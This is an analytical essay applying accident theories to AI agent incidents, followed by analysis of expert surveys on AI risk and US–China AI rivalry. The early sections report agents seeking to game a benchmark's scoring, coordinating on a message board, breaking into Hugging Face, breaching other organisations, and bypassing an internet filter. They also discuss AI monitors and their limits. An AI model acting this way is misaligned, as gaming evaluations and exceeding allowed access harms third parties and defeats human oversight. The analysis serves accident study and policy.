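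Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, with help from the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

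Many of these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent) have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the attack was pointless even as a way of cheating.

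### A normal accident or a preventable one?

Perrow's theory explains the first escapes well. OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent and to work together, which is useful when a task is possible and the other agents are colleagues. It had also given them a shared server for good practical reasons and, by mistake, some broken tasks. None of these factors looks alarming on its own. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to a definition of a normal accident.

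But AI accidents may not be as rare as Perrow's examples suggest. At Three Mile Island the failures coincided by chance, whereas AI agents actively look for combinations of weaknesses, so they may soon find a flaw that people would rarely stumble on. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the others. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If that agent can post its method on a message board, the others can use it too.

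By July, though, OpenAI's staff had seen the message board, the internet access and the takeover of the server. Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, so by his standard the attack on Hugging Face looks more like the Challenger disaster. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them.

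Vaughan's theory helps to explain the decision of 27 June. Responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but an alarm about hacking might well seem normal during a hacking test. The decision to restart on 7 July also looks like the treatment of the shuttle's seals, since staff repaired the damage they had found and carried on. However, Vaughan showed a standard slipping over several years, while OpenAI's published record covers about two months. The record doesn't include the responders' reasons or show whether a deadline or fear of a competitor influenced them. Competitive pressure is a plausible cause, but nobody has documented it.

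Perrow described a dilemma that fits the case better. Complex systems need people close to the work who can interpret a strange event and act on it, while tightly coupled systems need someone at the top who can see the whole and respond at once. Responders at OpenAI had identified the message board by 27 June but evidently didn't grasp its importance, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't have that information when they dealt with the crashed server a week later.

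The coupling was partly OpenAI's choice. Nobody can pause a reactor meltdown, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time with little loss, which left plenty of slack before the attack. Very little slack remained once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines, because they then gained control over several clusters of computers in under 13 hours.

Beck's idea applies only in part. The agents needed a flaw in another company's software, impossible tasks written by outside researchers, and passwords that strangers had left on public websites. OpenAI could have blamed any of these. But it ran the tests, kept the records and publicly admitted its role, so it was possible to find out who was responsible. That would have been harder if the agents had come from a company that kept poor records or said nothing.

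### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured tests. Perrow would call a wrong setting a component failure, which a company can prevent with better checks. These cases are therefore weaker evidence for his theory than the Hugging Face incident, though they suggest that OpenAI wasn't uniquely careless. The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's health data portal also exposed an organisation to a risk it hadn't agreed to.

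Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. If the same behaviour appears under different managers, better management at one company won't be enough to stop it.

Problems continued after OpenAI announced its reforms. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got around an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run. High-reliability theorists can point out that the company reacted much faster than in June. Perrow could answer that new barriers had led to a new way of getting around them.

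### The high-reliability reading

OpenAI's response to the July attack has several features that the Berkeley researchers would recognise. The company told the public one day after connecting its agents with the attack, shut down the model mainly responsible and brought in outside experts. It also now expects staff to pause the work if an alarm about an agent's behaviour is serious enough to page them and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. Staff therefore have to prove that carrying on is safe, whereas engineers on the night before the Challenger launch had to prove that flying was dangerous.

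The company also removed the package server from the research environment. Dulac and colleagues would probably consider this the best kind of remedy because it simplifies the system. OpenAI's other main remedy is to have AI monitor the agents' reasoning. The company says its new monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That is encouraging, but OpenAI is assessing its own product, and it is easier to catch an accident one has already studied.

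Extra safeguards help much less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two barriers fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a single cause also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating both, they fail together about 1 time in 900. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness hardly changes this. OpenAI now says its controls must be independent of one another. An AI monitor may not be very independent if its developers trained it in much the same way as the agents it watches.

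The outside investigators faced this problem too. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They found that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

Their review was less independent than a plane crash investigation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the questions and could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs were outside their remit. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report. But they admit considering how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future. Perrow warned that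 investigations are rarely disinterested and usually blame the people at the bottom. These investigators didn't do that, but they weren't allowed to examine the people at the top. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper inquiries, which would also assess whether a developer's repairs address the causes.

### From accidents to catastrophes

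The damage in July was limited. The agents obtained Hugging Face's internal passwords, some private data and four private collections of code, but OpenAI says its customers' data wasn't affected. High-reliability theorists can take this as a sign that defences worked, and Hugging Face did detect the break-in itself. But OpenAI's defences hadn't stopped the agents from gaining administrator-level access, and the damage seems to have been limited partly because the agents' goal happened to be improving a test score.

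Perrow discussed the same question after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a similar disaster, but only one did. The American government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad but weren't, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and a poor emergency response. Perrow concluded that catastrophes are hard to produce, and suspected that this is one reason powerful people keep building risky systems.

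Escapes like these are only mildly reassuring. Even if each of the 17 releases had carried a 5 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would have been about a 42 percent chance that none would. The handful of known AI incidents is even weaker evidence of how bad the next one could be.

Normal accident theory therefore gives good reason to expect serious AI accidents, but it doesn't establish that one of them will threaten humanity. For that to happen, AI agents would need access to something far more destructive than a website's servers, and people would have to fail to stop them for much longer. The theory does undermine the common reassurance that a company will keep such systems contained because it wants to and employs good engineers.

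### What would count against the theory

Critics complain that nobody can refute normal accident theory, because its supporters can count any accident as confirmation and otherwise say that one hasn't happened yet. Perrow's supporters can also decide after an accident that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled. The complaint is fair unless they specify beforehand which systems fit that description.

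Critics could test Perrow's theory by having outsiders rate each company's test environments for complexity and coupling before anything goes wrong. If the complex, tightly coupled ones had no more accidents than the rest, Perrow would be wrong about AI. Several years without a serious accident would also count against him, as long as companies hadn't simplified their systems and outsiders could check that they weren't hiding incidents. If the industry could expect four serious escapes a year, for example, the chance of a year without any would be only about 2 percent. Critics could also test his view of safeguards by checking whether new monitors prevent more accidents than they cause.

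Vaughan's theory is easier to test, because companies keep records of alarms. If staff regularly stopped a run at the first unexplained event, and didn't become more tolerant of such events as safe runs accumulated, her theory would describe AI companies poorly.

Researchers would need to compare accident rates, not just count accidents. If escapes doubled while agents' total working hours rose tenfold, the rate per hour would fall by 80 percent. Researchers would also need to study tests without accidents. Perrow pointed out that after an accident, investigators blame the conditions they find without looking at other plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Other AI companies have probably also used shared servers and impossible tasks. Until someone finds out how often their agents did not escape, nobody can say how much those conditions contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

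## What foreign-policy and security experts expect

Nobody yet knows how often AI agents escape their operators' control, so governments rely partly on what experts expect. Experts' answers seem to differ widely between surveys. In one, the typical national security professional put the chance of AI escaping human control within ten years at one in three. In another, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Much of the difference comes from whom the organisers asked and how they worded the questions.

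### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience of national security, including retired generals and former senior officials. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so their fears weren't a reaction to that news.

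*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which respondents ranked the top three threats that AI poses to US national security. Of the respondents, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, 51 percent automated disinformation, and 39 percent the gradual surrender of human agency to AI. In a separate question, 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. These results fit a realist view of international relations, but a question about threats to the United States invites people to think of foreign enemies. The misuse option also mentioned both biological and cyber weapons, so it could attract people who feared only one of them.

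The median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, or about 4 percent a year. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent and clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median. The Institute for Security and Technology confuses the median with a share of respondents on its website, where it says that 33 percent of them expected loss of control. One of the report's authors said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, according to Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, but a median of 33 percent doesn't support that.

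Respondents were less worried about mass death. According to the website, 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. A 5 percent chance over that period is about 0.2 percent a year. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many therefore seem to think AI could escape control without killing millions. They may picture something like a program that copies itself around the internet and does limited damage, or they may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

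IST also reported that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. Only 56 people answered both, and about 25 of them put the risk above their limit, nine in the same range as their limit and 22 below it. So fewer than half clearly thought the risk was too high. Of everyone who answered the question about their limit, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name one.

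The respondents' views on policy combine liberal hopes with realist doubts. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but only 44 percent thought international coordination would be effective against catastrophic AI risks. They had less confidence in coordination than in any other remedy listed.

### Foreign-policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a broader group about the world in 2035. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, though about a third covered only the first two sections. Respondents used two sliders to indicate how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread and how well governments' rules would fit together. The published results reverse both scales, so a high governance score means coherent rules, although a high number on the original slider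 meant fragmented ones.

Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent of experts expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to. Only 10 percent chose a position near the middle. People have more reason to fear domination by one government or company if only a few actors can build frontier AI, but misuse is the more pressing fear if dozens can. Any agreement to limit AI would then also need many more signatories.

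The CFR respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80 percent expected it to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5 percent thought their own countries' institutions were keeping pace with AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident would lead to more coherent rules. Brandt and Segal also say that respondents expected military AI to make conflict between great powers more likely, because of faster cyberattacks, rushed decisions and weapons that escape control. They don't say how large a majority held this view.

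The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 experts from 72 countries in November and December 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036*. Fifty-eight percent expected AI to match or exceed human abilities at any task by 2036. Yet 56 percent thought AI would have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade, while 32 percent did not. Respondents were more pessimistic about the world overall, with 63 percent expecting it to be worse off in 2036 and more than 40 percent expecting another world war. Only 14 percent named job losses and disruption from technologies such as AI as the biggest threat to prosperity, up from 6 percent a year earlier.

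### Why only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. They included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category, at 11 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. The paper appeared in March 2026, but respondents answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

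The 3 percent figure for existential risk doesn't include everyone who worried about losing control of AI. The full table in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to the existential-risk figure gives at most 12 percent, and probably less because one answer could count in up to three categories. Even 12 percent would be a small minority, though about four times the headline figure.

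The same survey shows how much the question format matters. When the researchers could choose several harms from a list, 77 percent chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the open question, 8.8 percent named it. A list reminds people of harms they wouldn't have thought of, and they can choose one without giving up the others. An open question that allows only one answer leaves out their other worries.

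Neither format measures how likely people think a danger is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and widespread fraud a 95 percent chance could reasonably name either as the bigger worry. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* belongs to a series of surveys that ask for probabilities instead. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 percent.

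| Survey | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing that worries people most | 3 percent named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median of 5 percent |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security professionals, 2026 | Chance of extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1 percent |
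| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security professionals, 2026 | Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33 percent |

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking questions like AI Impacts' treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The objection is fair, since researchers can know how to train a model without knowing how governments will respond to it. But their own question shows only that few AI researchers have extinction foremost in mind, and can't show that researchers consider it unlikely.

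A poll about Taiwan is a cleaner test of how question format changes answers. In May 2025, the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project asked American international relations scholars whether China would use military force against Taiwan within a year. About half could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know", and 5 percent of them said yes. The others rated the likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100, and *Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) gives their average answer as 30. A newspaper could truthfully report either that almost no scholars expected an attack or that scholars on average saw a 30 percent chance of one.

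The two results may reflect the same opinions. In the first group, 59 percent said no and 36 percent said they didn't know. Suppose that on a slider those who said yes would have chosen 75, those who said no 15, and those who didn't know 50. The average would be about 31, and more than half of that would come from the people who didn't know. Some of the alarming averages in surveys about AI may also be high partly because people who don't know put the slider in the middle.

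Organisers also affect how survey results look when they combine answers. Tech Brew reports that 54 percent of the AI researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw about equal benefits and risks, and 9 percent saw more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues write that for 87 percent the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. They could have written just as accurately that for 42 percent the risks outweigh or balance the benefits.

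### The missing survey of scholars

None of these surveys shows what sociologists or international relations scholars in general think about AI. TRIP is well placed to find out, because it tries to contact every international relations scholar at an American college or university. But its May 2025 poll, which 726 of 5,332 scholars answered, had no question about AI. Its October 2024 poll covered the presidential election (Tierney 2024, *Snap Poll 21 Report*). The latest full survey on TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* page dates from 2022, before most of the current debate about AI. Jones, Lynch and Telhami did ask scholars of the Middle East about the use of AI in the classroom.

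There seems to be no comparable survey of sociologists, so the spread of opinion within the two disciplines is unmeasured. Anyone who writes that "most sociologists" dismiss or share the larger fears is guessing from the people who publish on the subject.

The arguments of the main schools are also a poor guide to how many scholars fear AI. In the 2025 TRIP poll, 18 percent of scholars called themselves constructivists, 15 percent realists and 14 percent liberals, while 41 percent said they didn't use any such approach. Even if every realist feared an AI arms race, that would be only about one scholar in seven.

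### Who answers and who asks

People who think AI is important are more likely to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to those who finished. Suppose only 37 percent of those invited expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, but they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Then 54 percent of respondents would hold that view. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

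The majority view in the CFR survey depended on the ages of the respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. People aged 65 or over made up 41 percent of those who gave their age. Without them, about 57 percent would have expected concentration, which would have reversed the overall result. Nobody knows which age group is right, but a result that depends on the age of CFR's members is weak evidence of what experts in general expect.

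Inviting more people to a survey doesn't prevent bias in who replies. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors, and about 4 percent gave usable answers. Researchers who fear extinction may have been especially keen to reply, or may have ignored a survey from a centre for "responsible innovation", and we can't tell which from the paper.

The organisers have their own positions on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the IST survey and was a partner in it, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, though IST says its funders don't determine its conclusions. O’Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers should attend to present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team asked the kind of question likely to produce a figure that supports its position. Asking for the probability of catastrophe can make experts seem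 fearful of it, because even 5 percent sounds alarming, while asking for their single biggest worry can make them seem unafraid. This needn't be dishonest, since people naturally ask about what they think matters.

Loyalty to a profession or country may also influence the answers. Only 0.2 percent of the AI researchers' answers, from about seven people, mentioned international competition or conflict, although more than half of the security professionals expected AI to make it worse. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky would say that each group picks the dangers that suit its way of life. A simpler explanation is that people notice the dangers they are trained to look for. The IST sample was entirely American, and Chinese officials might well rank American AI among their top threats.

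### What expert opinion can show

These surveys are best at showing what influential people believe. Karl Mueller argued that such beliefs matter for stability even if they are wrong. If many American officials expect AI to bring the United States and China closer to conflict, they may prepare for it in ways that alarm Beijing. Despite its small sample, the IST survey is useful evidence of such beliefs because its respondents have advised or commanded the people who make these decisions.

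Expert surveys are much weaker evidence of what will happen. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that specialists' long-range political forecasts were often less accurate than simple statistical rules. Experts recruited through their colleagues are also more likely to share the same mistakes.

Agreement between very different groups is more informative. AI researchers answering an open question in 2024 and security professionals choosing from a list in 2026 both put deliberate misuse first. Both groups could be wrong, but neither the question format nor loyalty to one profession easily explains their agreement.

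Organisers could test how far to trust their experts by also asking questions that will be settled soon, such as whether another company's AI agents will break into an outside organisation within a year. They could score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An expert who said 75 percent would score about 0.06 if the event happened and 0.56 if it didn't. After a few dozen questions, organisers could give more weight to the experts with the best records. Good one-year forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts for 2050, but they would be a better reason to trust someone than a job title.

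## Are the United States and China in an AI race?

Many American security professionals fear that AI will make escalation with China more likely, and politicians in Washington often speak of an AI race between the two countries as a fact. Whether there is one depends on what "race" means. American and Chinese companies compete for customers, but that doesn't mean their governments are building AI weapons in response to each other or trying to reach superintelligence first.

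### What counts as an arms race

International relations scholars usually keep the term "arms race" for rivals who build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two countries with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies. Both must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25.

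Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met all of Wallace's conditions except the one on spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He also pointed out that AI is more like electricity than a missile, and quoted Heather Roff, who had written in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". That year, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that America was potentially losing the AI arms race to China (Foreign Policy, 2019).

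Scharre's spending test is hard for AI to meet. If a country spent 1 percent of its military budget on AI and kept its other military spending constant, it could double its AI spending four years in a row, to 16 times the original amount, without its total military budget growing by 10 percent in any year. The race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was mainly in battleships, so it seems fairer to look at AI weapons separately.

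It is harder to show that two countries are reacting to each other's military spending than to show that their spending is growing. In a simplified version of a model that the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the 1930s, each country spends a fixed sum for its own reasons, plus a fraction *k* of what its rival spends. If one country raises its fixed sum by $10 billion and *k* is 0.5 for both, its spending settles about $13 billion higher and its rival's about $7 billion higher. If *k* is 0.9, the increases are about $53 billion and $47 billion, and if *k* is 1 or more, spending never settles. If *k* is zero, neither country responds to the other, but their budgets could still look like an arms race. For example, two governments that both watched the war in Ukraine might buy more drones at the same time.

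Scharre prefers to call the rivalry a security dilemma, and he worries that talk of a race will make armies skip tests. He cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that armies cut corners under pressure, but not that the pressure has to come from a foreign rival.

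### Drones and military budgets

American military spending looks more like an arms race now than it did when Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and military supply lines. A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The new request would raise the budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $226 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Part of that increase comes from a change in accounting, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all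 the department's unmanned programmes, including training and maintenance.

Congress may not provide the money. The $53.6 billion, along with $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, depends on a separate $350 billion bill. The Senate's regular defence bill gives the autonomous warfare group only an extra $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. By early December the separate bill seemed unable to advance, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Without that bill, the administration's request would be about 9 percent above the previous year's budget, which is below Wallace's threshold even before adjusting for inflation.

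It is also unclear how much of the build-up is a response to China. Pentagon officials told reporters that they wanted to learn from Ukraine's drone warfare, and Task & Purpose adds that Israel and Iran have shown what cheap drones can do. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among US adversaries, but it also names Russia, Iran and North Korea. These reasons are compatible, because an army can copy Ukraine to prepare for a war with China.

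China publishes its total defence budget but not how much it spends on military AI. The official budget rose by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is faster than the growth Wallace treats as normal but slower than the growth in his arms races. Many outside analysts think the true total is higher. Without better Chinese figures, nobody can show that both countries' AI weapons are growing simultaneously, as an arms race requires.

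In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still denied that there was a spending race. He said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" between armed forces to learn to use it. His figure doesn't conflict with the much larger drone request, because a remote-controlled drone may contain very little AI.

### Keeping chips from China

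The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These controls don't add weapons to American forces, so they fall outside Wallace's definition. They are still good evidence of rivalry between the two governments, because the United States gives up its own companies' sales to slow China down.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first went on sale in 2022, whereas frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips or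 more. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. It took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new rule suggests that the old ones left large gaps. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also claimed on social media that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. His claim needs independent confirmation, but if he is right, the controls have failed in their main purpose with at least four companies.

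Officials will consider licence applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so the new rule's strictness will depend on their decisions. Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to Chinese customers after two or three years, when newer chips will have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Under that plan, China could keep buying Nvidia's chips but would not get the newest ones.

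China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times reports that Beijing had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November. Each government is therefore willing to hurt the other's technology industry, which may be dangerous but is closer to a trade war than an arms race.

### How far behind is China?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in October that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA. In early 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. Such estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they may miss stronger models that companies keep private.

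A seven-month gap can sound small or large. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30 percent as long. An adherent of the dominance doctrine would think that lead could be decisive, while someone who expects AI to take decades to spread, as Jeffrey Ding does, would hardly care about it.

The United States also has far more private money. Investors put $104 billion into American AI start-ups in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*. China has many capable engineers, lower costs and a government that is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the power grid, partly for AI. The think tank CEPA warns that there are enough statistics on the AI "race" to support any story if they are chosen selectively. It recommends judging companies by revenue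 and market share, which is sensible for commercial rivalry but reveals little about military strength.

### What Beijing wants

Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite the chief executive of Alibaba, who has called it the company's primary objective. The government's aims are less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI.

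The Chinese government has been much more specific about putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for achieving AGI. The plan clearly puts adoption first, which fits Ding's argument, although a published plan wouldn't mention a secret project.

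Beijing responds to American progress. In the spring of 2024, when many Chinese companies relied on Meta's free Llama models, officials pressed them to build their own. The Hindustan Times article says that ten government agencies called one leading company in a single month, and that the government relaxed regulations and provided funding. DeepSeek's success nine months later brought more state support and spurred on American companies. According to the article, Beijing feared that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to stop China's rise, a fear that does not require believing in superintelligence.

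The Geneva talks in May 2024 also suggest that Beijing wasn't thinking mainly about superintelligence. Four attendees told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Delegates who suspected a trap would have had reason to hide their views, so what they said is only modest evidence of what Beijing believed. By November 2026, Xi was calling for AI to stay under human control.

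Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, called the race narrative "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the strong version of the narrative, like the dominance doctrine, assumes a lasting lead, but he accepts that AI might plausibly make such a lead possible. The race could therefore become real, especially if Chinese leaders hear often enough that Washington is racing for permanent superiority and decide they must do the same.

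Even if two governments were both rushing to build superintelligence, they might not be in an arms race in the ordinary sense. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly even in a country's own interest. The Trojans would have gained nothing by dragging the horse inside before a neighbouring city could. This is the version of the two-state game in which a state does worse by racing alone than it would if both held back.

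### What leaders said in 2026

American leaders talked about both racing and caution, sometimes in the same speech. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster because "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", Lawfare reports. Because this was an order, it is better evidence of how the Pentagon will behave than a campaign speech would be.

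The administration became more interested in talks after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that officials regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Realists would have expected an American cyberweapon to alarm Beijing, but they have more trouble explaining why it also alarmed Washington. Fear of losing control, or of the model falling into the wrong hands, explains Washington's alarm better than fear of China does.

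In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should manage shared risks but "harbour no illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump boasted that the United States led the world in "superintelligence". The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reports that he promised to block any global regulation that might restrain it, although he admitted that the technology had some bad elements. His administration uses "superintelligence" as its ordinary word for AI, so his boast isn't evidence of a programme to build machines cleverer than any human.

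### Which theory fits best?

The record gives each theory some support and some trouble.

| | What it leads one to expect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Governments respond to each other's capabilities, however friendly their leaders sound | China's push in 2024; the chip rule that took effect during a warm summit | Washington's alarm at an American model |
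| Constructivism | Talk of a race comes first and encourages one | Arms race talk in 2019, when AI took up under 1 percent of the US defence budget | Friendlier talk in November 2026 didn't stop the chip rule |
| Diffusion view | Leads don't last, and wide use matters more than invention | Chinese models only months behind; China's adoption targets | None yet, since it makes predictions about decades |

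The timing of the chip rule is the best evidence for realism over constructivism. Trump called Xi a friend in the same week that the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips. A constructivist can reply that years of hostile talk had already made chips a security issue, and that one friendly summit couldn't undo that. This reply may be right, but it makes constructivism harder to test.

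The chip controls in general fit all three views. Realists see a state holding back a rival, and constructivists see officials treating a commercial product as a danger. Ding's supporters can argue that a country short of chips will also struggle to put AI to wide use. His theory is about which country gains in the end, so it would still hold even if both governments were racing, as long as the winner didn't gain much.

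### What evidence would settle it

A state programme to build superintelligence would be the clearest sign of a race for it. For example, Beijing might take the best chips from Alibaba and DeepSeek and give them to a single secret laboratory. If Congress eventually pays for the government-owned AI infrastructure, what the Pentagon trains on it will be better evidence of such a race than the $46 billion price.

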